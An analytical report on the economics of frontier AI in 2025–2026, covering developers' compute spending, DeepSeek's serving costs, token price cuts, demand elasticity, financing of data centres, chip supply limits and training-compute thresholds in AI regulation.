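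Fourfold growth in spending is enough to sustain the long-run trend in training compute. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, as Hao and Merrill assumed, four times the money buys about 5.5 times as many. Anthropic could then make its largest training run five times bigger every year without giving it a larger share of spending. The third quarter's expensive short-term compute lowers that figure, as would moving chips to serving.

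These accounts will become harder to compare over time. Until recently Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, which spreads the cost over several years and can move part of it into interest, an expense that the operating result excludes.

### One day of serving at DeepSeek

In *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported the tokens, chips and cost of serving its open-weight models V3 and R1 for 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. Anthropic's prospectus leaves out this kind of detail.

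DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the day cost 226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072. It then calculated what the day's tokens would have earned if every user had paid R1's prices:

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input already in the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
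| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |
| Total | 776 billion | | about $562,000 |

DeepSeek described this as a profit margin of 545%, meaning that profit was 5.45 times the cost. The same figures give a gross margin of 84.5%.

DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower, because V3 was cheaper than R1, people used its website and app for free, and it gave discounts at quiet hours. At V3's prices the same tokens would have earned about $281,000, a margin of 69%. Charging R1's full price on about 15.5% of the tokens would have covered the rent. The calculation leaves out staff and research, and the $2 rent is assumed rather than taken from DeepSeek's accounts.

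The whole day's cost, including input processing, comes to about 52 cents per million output tokens. So in early 2025, a provider with heavy traffic could serve a model with more than 600 billion total parameters for well under a dollar per million output tokens, even on chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market.

The disclosure also allows a rare comparison of training and serving costs for one model family. DeepSeek had reported that V3's final training run used 2.79 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at the same rental price, not counting earlier research and experiments. At February's daily spending rate, serving would have cost as much after 64 days.

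### Moving chips between serving and research

A developer can move chips between serving customers and research within hours. DeepSeek used all its servers for customers during the day and moved some to research and training at night, when fewer people were using its models. Serving took 278 servers at the busiest time and about 227 on average, leaving an average of some 410 chips free, or 9,800 chip-hours a day. That would be useful for experiments, but it would take more than nine months to match the computing used in V3's final run. Final runs also need thousands of chips working together for weeks, so a developer can't easily fit one into the quiet hours.

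When chips are scarce all day, a company that uses more of them for research can serve fewer tokens to customers. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers to free resources for future models. In 2026 Anthropic instead limited subscribers' access to Claude Fable 5.

Because subscribers pay a fixed fee, a company can limit their use to free chips for research or for customers who pay by the token. This doesn't reduce revenue immediately, though it will later if subscribers leave for a rival.

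Anthropic also rented chips from companies with capacity to spare. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, has begun renting out some of its data centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. A developer with more chips than it needs to serve its own users can therefore earn money by renting them to a rival to serve the rival's customers, but this leaves the developer with fewer chips for training.

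Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute can't be assigned to serving or research with much confidence. Even if it ran only customers' requests, it may have freed cheaper chips elsewhere for research. But Anthropic was willing to pay well above its usual rate for more capacity, so it had few chips to spare from either use.

### How the shares compare with theory

Erdil's rule predicts a training share of 37% to 67%, depending on which technique a developer uses to trade training compute for serving compute. Anthropic's research share was 60% in 2025, and OpenAI's was between half and two thirds. These shares fall in or near the predicted range, but only if all research compute counts as training.

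If only final training runs count as training, the largest developers are far below the range. If Anthropic spent 10% of its research compute budget on final runs in 2025, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs would have cost about $410 million, or 13% of its combined spending on final runs and serving. If it spent 22.6%, as MiniMax did, final runs would still be only 26% of the combined total. The smaller companies come closer to the range. MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million over a year, while serving cost $38 million in nine months.

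Experiments that improve a training method make the final run more effective, and synthetic data goes directly into that run, so both belong with training in Erdil's sense. But a developer can reuse what it learns from experiments in later models, and some experiments lead nowhere. The right definition probably lies between the two, so the evidence is consistent with the theory but barely tests it.

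The rule compares the compute used to develop a model with the compute later used to serve it, whereas a year's accounts compare that year's research with the serving of models developed earlier. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the delay between development and serving is short. If it is half a year and spending grows fourfold a year, spending doubles between a model's development and its serving. A company that spent equal amounts on developing and serving each model would then report twice as much spending on research as on serving, a research share of 67%. Correcting for this delay lowers Anthropic's 2025 research share from 60% to about 43%, which is still within the predicted range.

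### Why the accounts can't price a single model

A developer's accounts combine the figures for all its models. Anthropic serves several models on shared chips, and one training run may supply a base or synthetic data for several products, so there is no single correct way to divide the costs among them. Without a breakdown by model, nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude Fable 5 earned back its training cost.

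According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic's filing does not report how many tokens it processed, its revenue or cost per token, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use. They point out that American regulators already make oil and gas producers report their output, average selling price and average production cost, and want similar rules for AI developers. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic does not disclose in the filing how much it pays each of them. The same companies supply its chips, so an outsider can't fully separate sales commissions from the cost of computing.

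Token counts would show whether the average cost of serving was falling, but not whether the cause was smaller models, better chips, larger batches or shorter answers. DeepSeek came closest to reporting on single models, but it combined the figures for V3 and R1 and chose which day's figures to publish.

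## Market data: prices, customers and competition

A developer's accounts don't show whether any one model paid for itself, but the sum it has to do is simple. It recovers the cost of a training run through its margin, which here means the price of a token less the cost of serving it:

tokens needed to break even = cost of the run ÷ margin per token

A $500 million training run breaks even after 100 trillion tokens if the margin is $5 per million tokens. If a rival's cheaper model forces the margin down to $1, breaking even takes 500 trillion. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers buy access to hundreds of models, served just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025.

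A margin of $5 per million tokens is high when averaged over all tokens. If 90% of an agent's tokens are cached input, 8% are new input and 2% are output, average revenue at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices is $1.62 per million tokens, before serving costs.

The developer also has limited time to recover the $500 million. If it sells 20 trillion tokens a month at a margin of $5 per million tokens, it earns $100 million a month and breaks even in five months. If the margin shrinks by 20% a month, monthly earnings fall from $100 million to $80 million to $64 million, and the total never reaches $500 million. If sales also grow tenfold a year, the developer breaks even in the sixth month, provided customers don't leave for a newer model first.

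The sum also leaves out experiments and failed runs. If final runs are a tenth of research spending, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the developer must sell about ten times as many tokens to pay for all its research.

### Prices for old and new abilities

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen very fast. Epoch AI tracked six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of matching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on difficult science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 did better on the same questions for 12 cents. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist.

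Prices of the models on sale have fallen much more slowly. Du (2026) sorted models into tiers and found that prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, falling by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Flagship prices showed almost no trend, partly because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

These findings are compatible because developers keep the price of their best model high while cheaper models catch up with last year's best. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-class ability fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet customers on OpenRouter paid about the same per token throughout 2025, around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, because they moved to better models.

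### The price changes of 2026

Developers of closed models rarely used to change prices after launch. In Demirer and colleagues' data, weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open ones. But in July 2026 OpenAI cut two GPT-5.6 prices three weeks after introducing the models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Axios added that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

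Willison quotes the launch prices, and OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) confirms the cuts of 80% for Luna, the cheapest version, and 20% for Terra, the middle one. OpenAI kept the price of Sol, the most capable version, unchanged until August, then cut it by more than 20%, as Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026) reported. In September OpenAI replaced Luna and Sol with cheaper GPT-6 versions, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

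In May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* (2026), which took the figures from the company's pricing page. In August, DeepSeek more than quadrupled the peak-hour price, according to Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). DeepSeek (2026) confirmed the date of the change and said off-peak rates would be half the peak rates.

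| Model | Earlier price per million output tokens | Later prices in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 | $1.20 from 30 July; its successor, GPT-6 Luna, $0.50 from 22 September |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $15 | $12 from 30 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $20 by September; its successor, GPT-6 Sol, $10 from 22 September |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $3.48 | $0.87, made permanent in May; $3.96 at peak and $1.98 off-peak from 16 August |
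| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.28 | $1.32 at peak and $0.66 off-peak from 16 August |

In its filing, quoted by Nolan, Anthropic said that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters. That is about 3% of what the quarter's revenue would otherwise have been, and more than the whole cost of the $500 million run. The figure doesn't measure what Anthropic lost, though, because lower prices probably brought in some of the quarter's extra use, and large customers often negotiate discounts whether or not a rival is cheaper.

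### Why a price cut doesn't reveal its cause

OpenAI credited its July price cuts to more efficient serving. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs the model, which helped cut the cost of serving it by 20%, and that experiments Sol ran had made token generation over 15% more efficient. If those gains multiply, they lower the cost per token by about 30%, which is enough to cover Terra's 20% price cut but far short of Luna's 80%. The rest of Luna's cut could have come from other improvements, which OpenAI listed without figures, or from a smaller margin. The effects of competition and efficiency on prices are also hard to separate, because a developer whose serving costs fall can keep the saving unless a rival forces it to lower prices.

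Open-weight models can help separate the effects of cost and competition on price. Many firms can serve the same open model, so competition should hold its price close to cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by a team at MIT, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year, then looked at open models alone to control for competition. The method is sensible but imperfect. Demirer and colleagues found that providers often charged very different prices for the same open model. Faster providers charged more, but speed explained only part of the spread.

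Scarce chips can also raise the price of a model that hasn't changed, as DeepSeek's prices show. When it launched V4, the company blamed the high price of the Pro version on "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to a Reuters report relayed by Digital Pakistan. It said it raised prices in August to allocate resources "more reasonably", and its off-peak discount encourages customers to move work to quieter hours.

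### Complaints about bills

By mid-2026, many companies were complaining about what they spent on AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The article also cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. It includes a consultant's anecdote about an unnamed client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

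The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, said he did not want another tenfold increase, and the company now sends some users' requests to open-weight models. He also considered the best models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. For those tasks, Tinder gains nothing from a stronger model and has no reason to pay more once an open-weight model is good enough too.

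According to the same report, the American telecoms company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day, runs around 40% of its AI work on open models and plans to raise that share to 70% within a year. If the share of work matches the share of tokens, the increase would move 13.5 billion tokens a day to open models, and each dollar saved per million tokens would be worth about $4.9 million a year. AT&T's volume also helps show how hard it can be to break even. A developer needs twelve customers of that size to sell 100 trillion tokens in six months, and 61 to sell 500 trillion.

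Other evidence suggests that switching to open-weight models was still uncommon in mid-2026. Ruwitch (2026), in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, described US startups that had switched. But Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that open-weight models were "far from the norm" in large companies, outside a few niches. PwC's chief AI engineer told Kulp that clients talked about them constantly but were not yet using them at scale. A month later, speakers at a conference held by The Information said that open models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were helping them control costs. Customers can therefore gain from open-weight models without using them, because the threat of switching helps bring down the price of closed models.

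### Sending easy requests to cheap models

A company can use a router, software that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it, instead of choosing one model for everything. Ramp, a financial software company, says its internal router cuts its AI costs by more than 25% while handling trillions of tokens a day, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*. OpenAI recommends a similar split among its own models, with Sol planning a coding job and Luna writing and testing the well-specified parts.

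The possible savings from using cheaper models grew in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens and GPT-6 Luna costs $0.50. A customer that gets 80% of its output from Luna and the rest from Astra pays an average of $10.40 per million instead of $50. It can also try Luna first and resend only the failures to Astra. If the answers are equally long and checking them is free, this saves money on output whenever Luna succeeds more than 1% of the time. In practice, checking is the obstacle, because an unnoticed wrong answer can cost far more than the tokens.

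Routing reduces sales of the largest model, which have to cover its training cost. At the same margin, breaking even takes five times as long if customers send the model a fifth of their tokens instead of all of them. The developer loses less if customers send the rest to a cheap model of its own, which can't happen if it sells only a large model.

### Studies of demand

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used OpenRouter data to show that customers adopt new models within weeks and that many apps use several models at once. Some new models mainly took customers from rivals, while others attracted new use.

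Fradkin then joined Demirer and two Microsoft economists in a larger study that replaced the first. They combined OpenRouter data with company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They mainly estimated price elasticity, the percentage change in tokens used when the price rises by 1%. They had 32,539 daily observations of open models sold by several providers.

| What the estimate holds constant | Price elasticity |
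|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 |
| The model on each day, and each provider's usual quality | −1.11 |

The first estimate is too small because better models cost more and also sell more, which hides part of the effect of price. The third estimate avoids this by comparing providers that sell the same model on the same day. An elasticity of −1.11 means that a provider that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue. The standard error is 0.22, so the true elasticity could easily be above or below −1.

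Even −1.11 overstates how much the whole market responds to price, because much of the extra usage after a price cut comes from customers who leave another provider of the same model. Some comes from OpenRouter's software, which picks a provider partly on price. Demirer and colleagues concluded that a general fall in prices is unlikely to increase total spending in the short run. They did not rule out a stronger response over several years, as firms find new uses for the technology.

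This matters for the break-even calculation because developers sell more tokens when prices fall. Suppose serving costs $2 per million tokens and competition cuts the price from $7 to $3, which lowers the margin from $5 to $1. At an elasticity of −1.11, use rises about 2.6-fold, but it would have to rise fivefold to keep total margin the same, so total margin falls by about half. At −0.5, use rises only 1.5-fold and the developer keeps less than a third of its original total margin. Each developer can still gain by undercutting the others, so prices fall even though developers as a group earn less.

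The study also measured how much customers care about using frontier models. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on Artificial Analysis's index, but the median token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored 0.44, and 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or below. Average scores ranged from 0.32 for translation to 0.51 for programming. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies and app developers, and programming accounts for nearly half of its recent use, so customers elsewhere in the economy may care less about the frontier than these figures suggest.

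### How much open-weight models take

Open-weight models are about 87–90% cheaper than closed models with the same index score. Competition to serve them is intense. The number of firms selling access to models rose from 27 to 90 in the year to December 2025, and more than 20 of them serve some popular open models.

Most use stayed with closed models anyway. Demirer and colleagues say that open models' share of tokens was consistently below 30%, but in their weekly data it rose to 45% in August 2025 and fell back to 25% in December. Tunguz (2025), using OpenRouter's figures, gives a usual share of 22–25% and a peak of 35%. He concludes that closed developers can still charge more for critical work, while open models take the customers who care most about cost. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may not capture real differences in ability, or that customers discount open models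 because of privacy, weaker support or unfamiliar brands. Customers therefore value closed models for more than their benchmark scores. But the data end before the price cuts and open-weight releases of 2026, so this extra value may be smaller now.

### The price of the strongest model

Prices at the top of the market rose while complaints about bills grew. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in August 2025. In April 2026 it charged $30 for GPT-5.5, about double the rate of the model before it, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026), and in September it charged $50 for Astra. The price gap within OpenAI's range widened too. GPT-5.6 Sol cost five times as much as Luna at launch, while Astra costs a hundred times as much as GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also charges twice as much for a faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the same ability.

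Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, the customers who complain the most, yet its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. It is unknown how much of that came from its most expensive models, so the growth is good evidence that businesses will pay for Claude but weaker evidence that they will pay for the largest version.

Whether a customer should pay for the best model depends on what a failure costs. In Cursor's coding test, the larger Claude Fable 5 had a success rate only half a percentage point higher than Claude Opus 5's and cost $9.09 more per task, or about $1,800 for each additional task solved. Few customers would pay that much for a routine code change. If the gap had been ten percentage points, each additional success would have cost about $91, less than a few hours of a programmer's time.

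Competition rewards small models on tasks that several models can already do, because customers then choose on price and speed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap, fast model that was not at the frontier, appeared to add to total use on OpenRouter when it launched, without taking much from rivals. Competition rewards the most capable model on tasks where the next-best model often fails and failure is expensive. As cheaper models improve, they can do more of these tasks, and customers start choosing on price and speed there too. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task.

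On OpenRouter, a model usually held first place for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it took almost all its sales from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly any from other companies. A new flagship can still be worth training even if it adds few sales, because without it customers might leave for a rival's next model.

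The number of close rivals also affects whether a training run is profitable. Suppose a developer expects to sell 200 trillion tokens over a model's life, at a margin of $5 per million if its model is the best on the market and $1 if it is not. With two equally matched developers, each has an even chance of leading and expects to earn $600 million, which is more than the $500 million cost of the training run. With three, each expects to earn about $467 million, so the run loses money on average. A developer that does not lead will probably also sell fewer tokens, which lowers the expected return in both cases.

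## Forecasts and arguments: can the market slow scaling without regulation?

A training run that would pay for itself against one evenly matched rival can lose money against two. Competition might therefore slow the growth of the largest runs even if no government did anything. The argument that it will has four steps:

1. Larger models cost more to serve.
2. Most customers will not pay the extra.
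3. Developers release only models that pay.
4. Developers therefore stop training larger models.

The first three steps are about models on sale. The fourth is about training, and it is much the weakest.

### Cost, customers and release

Larger models cost more to serve on the same chips in batches of the same size, but chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, so a developer that holds its serving cost per token constant can make its models about 1.5 times larger every year. Under the Chinchilla recipe, training text grows in proportion to model size, so training compute grows with the square of model size, or about 2.2-fold a year. That is well below the long-run trend of fivefold a year, but it is a low estimate because it leaves out better software, sparse designs and overtraining, which all let a developer use more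 training compute without raising the serving cost per token.

Customers began switching to cheaper models in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported data from Ramp, a financial software company, on what American businesses pay for tokens. The average price fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents by early September. Frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said that developers had cut prices and customers had moved to simpler models, and that some companies now steer their staff away from frontier models by default.

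These figures cover only Ramp's customers and mostly predate GPT-6 Astra. They also show frontier models with nearly half of all usage. Kharazian thought businesses compare each model with the others on sale, and that the mid-priced ones have become very good. He did not think businesses refuse to pay high prices. The second step therefore depends on how far ahead the largest model is, which changes with every release.

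Open-weight models hold prices down even though only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. The analyst Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* that Meta added to this downward pressure in October 2026 by publishing an 816-billion-parameter model three days after releasing a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder.

Meta is also an exception to the third step. Patience writes that Meta makes no money directly from either model. Its advertising business can pay for them, and Google can also fund its models from its other businesses. The pressure to release only profitable models is therefore greatest on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main product is their models.

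### Models that a developer trains for itself

Even if no customer would buy a larger model, a developer can use it to help train smaller ones, as Meta did with Behemoth. The developer can also use the model internally.

Both leading developers showed results from such models in late 2026. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. An internal Claude model found new results about lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Neither model had to be cheap enough to serve to millions of users. However, the models were not necessarily larger than those on sale, and either may simply have been newer.

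Such results can be worth money even without token sales. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) attributes part of a one-week rise in Anthropic's share price, from about $82 to over $110, to the cryptography news. A higher share price lets a company raise money for computing more cheaply.

The cost of internal use is also modest next to a leading developer's budget. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. At $1.62 per million tokens, the average price for an agent using Claude Fable 5.2, those tokens would cost about $97 million. With a model five times as expensive, they would cost about $490 million, or 15% of Anthropic's monthly compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. That would be a noticeable expense, but a leading developer could afford it, especially if the model sped up its research.

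In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Globaia, METR's figure for the trend in benchmark scores was higher than Anthropic's published one, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence from the public report.

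A developer that trains its largest models for internal research still needs income, so it remains under market pressure. But its decision to train a large model no longer depends on the price customers will pay for that model.

### One training run for cheap and costly uses

The slowdown argument also tends to overlook that a developer can use one pre-trained model in many ways, from answering a simple question in a single pass to working on a hard problem through thousands of attempts. If each use needed its own pre-trained model, a high serving cost in one use would limit the training run for that use. Instead, the developer pays for pre-training once, and a firm that downloads an open-weight model such as Llama 3 doesn't pay for it at all.

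On this view, the size of the largest run depends on how many chips a company can buy and how quickly its engineers learn to use them together. The trade-off with serving would start to matter only when companies could choose to spend more than about $50 billion on a single run. Training Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million in mid-2025. If the cost of the largest run grew 3.5-fold a year from there, in line with Epoch AI's trend, it would pass $50 billion in early 2029.

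This reply is strong for training compute but weaker for model size, because a model must compute with all its active parameters even to answer a simple question. A developer that wants one model for all its customers will therefore put extra compute into more training text, more reinforcement learning, or more experts, of which each token uses only a few. Its largest training run can keep growing while its number of active parameters hardly changes.

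### Chips, prices and investors

The case for a slowdown is stronger if it considers a developer's whole budget, because training and serving compete for scarce chips. The rental price of AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The sales a developer gives up to train a larger model are therefore worth more than before.

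Cutting the share of compute spent on research would delay training only briefly if a developer's total compute is growing quickly. Suppose its compute grows fourfold a year and it cuts the research share from a half to a quarter. Its research compute halves, but growth makes up the loss in six months. To slow its research for several years, the developer would have to keep cutting the share, and it can't do that for long without falling behind in the next generation of models.

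Falling prices reduce the money for the next training run more directly. After a 41% price cut, a developer has to sell 1.7 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. If serving costs stay at 40 cents per million tokens, its margin falls from 75 cents to 28, and it has to sell 2.7 times as many tokens to earn the same total margin. With demand growing tenfold a year, reaching that volume takes about five months. If demand only doubled each year, it would take 17 months, and prices might well have fallen again by then. The calculation overstates the harm to developers, because part of the fall in Ramp's average came from customers choosing models that are cheaper to serve.

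Until the summer, revenue grew quickly despite the price cuts. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic's growth then slowed. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, and other executives briefed major investors to calm their concerns about the third quarter, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*.

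Public investors might demand profits sooner than private ones did, and the easiest way to raise profits is to cut research. Anthropic's first months as a listed company are weak evidence for this. Pejic reports that its listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion people had expected, but that it raised $107 billion in all. Without counting revenue, that would pay for over two and a half years of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending, or 13 months if spending keeps growing fourfold a year.

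Shareholders also have little power to make Anthropic change course. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share that the founders control carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the directors. Investors who dislike the spending can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but they can't outvote the founders.

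OpenAI is more exposed. Pejic puts its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, against Anthropic's $17 billion, with an operating loss 24 times as large. He thinks a listing would value OpenAI well below its last private target of $1.25 trillion. Pejic is a commentator arguing a position, and the two companies' accounts differ. But if he is right, investors will slow OpenAI while giving Anthropic more to spend, so the industry's largest training run might not shrink.

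### Borrowing against future revenue

A developer can get a data centre built before it has the money to pay for it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows a $50 billion programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annual revenue rate was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent almost all of the $50 billion.

About $34.5 billion of the financing buys chips that Google designed. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, has agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that portion. They wanted 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no such guarantee and is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion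 pays for five data centres, and Google gives similar support to the firm that rents them.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The evidence supports this for Anthropic in early 2026, when much of the lending took place before its revenue surged, but it is less clear how lenders would behave after a bad year. The guarantees come from suppliers that gain from the same boom, so a fall in demand for tokens would hurt Anthropic and Broadcom and lower the value of the chips at the same time. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of bonds vulnerable if token prices don't keep up. Smaller cloud companies issued these bonds to build data centres before they had tenants.

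Debt can also lead developers to train less. Anthropic has to make its lease payments whether its chips serve customers or run experiments, but only serving customers brings in money immediately. After a shock, the quickest way to cover the payments would be to move chips from research to serving.

### The limit of world supply

Chip supply limits how much compute a company can rent, even if it has unlimited credit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half. By Epoch AI's later figures, the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total, which is 38% of the world total if new chips take three months to install and 51% if they take six.

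OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute can't rise forever. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry that supplies them. To keep quadrupling, they would need the world's spending on chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI sharply accelerated economic growth. Using revenue, You and Bye reach a similar conclusion. If the two companies kept tripling their sales every year, their combined revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

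Growth in new chips has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The table gives the date at which a training run would reach 2×10^29 FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's total, if the record grew at various rates from July 2025:

| Growth in the largest run per year | Where the rate comes from | Date |
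|---|---|---|
| 5× | Trend since 2020 | Spring 2029 |
| 3× | Growth of the world's stock of AI compute in 2025 | End of 2030 |
| 2.5× | Recent growth in computing power sold per quarter | Early 2032 |
| 2.2× | Model size rises only as fast as chips get cheaper | Early 2033 |

Such a run would come less than four years later at the slowest rate than at the fastest. A developer can also postpone the supply limit by giving one run a larger share of its compute. If the largest run uses 5% of a developer's annual compute, and the run's compute grows fivefold a year while the total triples, its share reaches half after four and a half years. By then the developer would have little compute left for customers or experiments, and the shortage would have started to constrain it well before.

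### Earlier forecasts of a slowdown

Earlier predictions of a slowdown usually rested on hardware limits. One forecast from before GPT-5 gave a 33% chance that the number of chips used for the largest training runs would grow much more slowly right after GPT-5. Large data centres then drew around 100 megawatts. GPT-5 might need 250,000 chips and 250 megawatts, and GPT-6 might need ten times as much, which would take years to build.

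Growth did slow, but it slowed with GPT-5 itself and mostly for reasons other than electricity. GPT-6 Astra used somewhat more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than the 2.5 million in the forecast, though each was much faster than the forecast's chips. Electricity was less of an obstacle than the forecast assumed. Epoch AI now estimates that companies can build a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data centre in about two years.

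In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030 if money were not a constraint. It expected power to run short first, then chips. Its estimates for a single site of 1 to 5 gigawatts ranged from 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP. Whether anyone would attempt a run that large depended on companies' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. By late 2026 Anthropic alone had signed commitments for about $895 billion, so that condition now looks much more likely to be met.

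Training time may also limit scaling. Epoch AI found that longer training runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Companies don't want to wait a year for a model while their methods go out of date, so runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Losing that third, measured in orders of magnitude, would reduce fivefold growth to about threefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. This limit is unrelated to the cost of serving, so a slowdown in the largest runs wouldn't prove that the market had caused it.

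### What laws based on training compute miss

Several governments have used training compute to decide which models to supervise. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, as did a US executive order that the next administration revoked. Legislators chose the measure because they could check it before release and because more compute had reliably produced more capable models.

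Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives an example of how a developer could stay below a training-compute threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more serving compute per task. This example is extreme. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a trade of that size is possible only where a computer can check answers with little compute. Ord also expects the most capable systems to still come from large training runs.

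Small models trained with the help of large ones are a second gap. Maverick's own pre-training was probably below the European threshold, but that of its teacher, Behemoth, was above it, so Maverick's status depends on how much of Behemoth's compute regulators count toward Maverick's total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists other ways around the threshold, including fine-tuning an existing model and reusing parts of one.

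A threshold may also miss models that a company keeps to itself. According to Ord, the European rules require oversight only when a developer places a model on the EU market. Ansari cites legal research finding that the Act covers AI systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how those duties would apply to running a model. Whether the rules cover internal models matters a lot if developers keep their best models for research.

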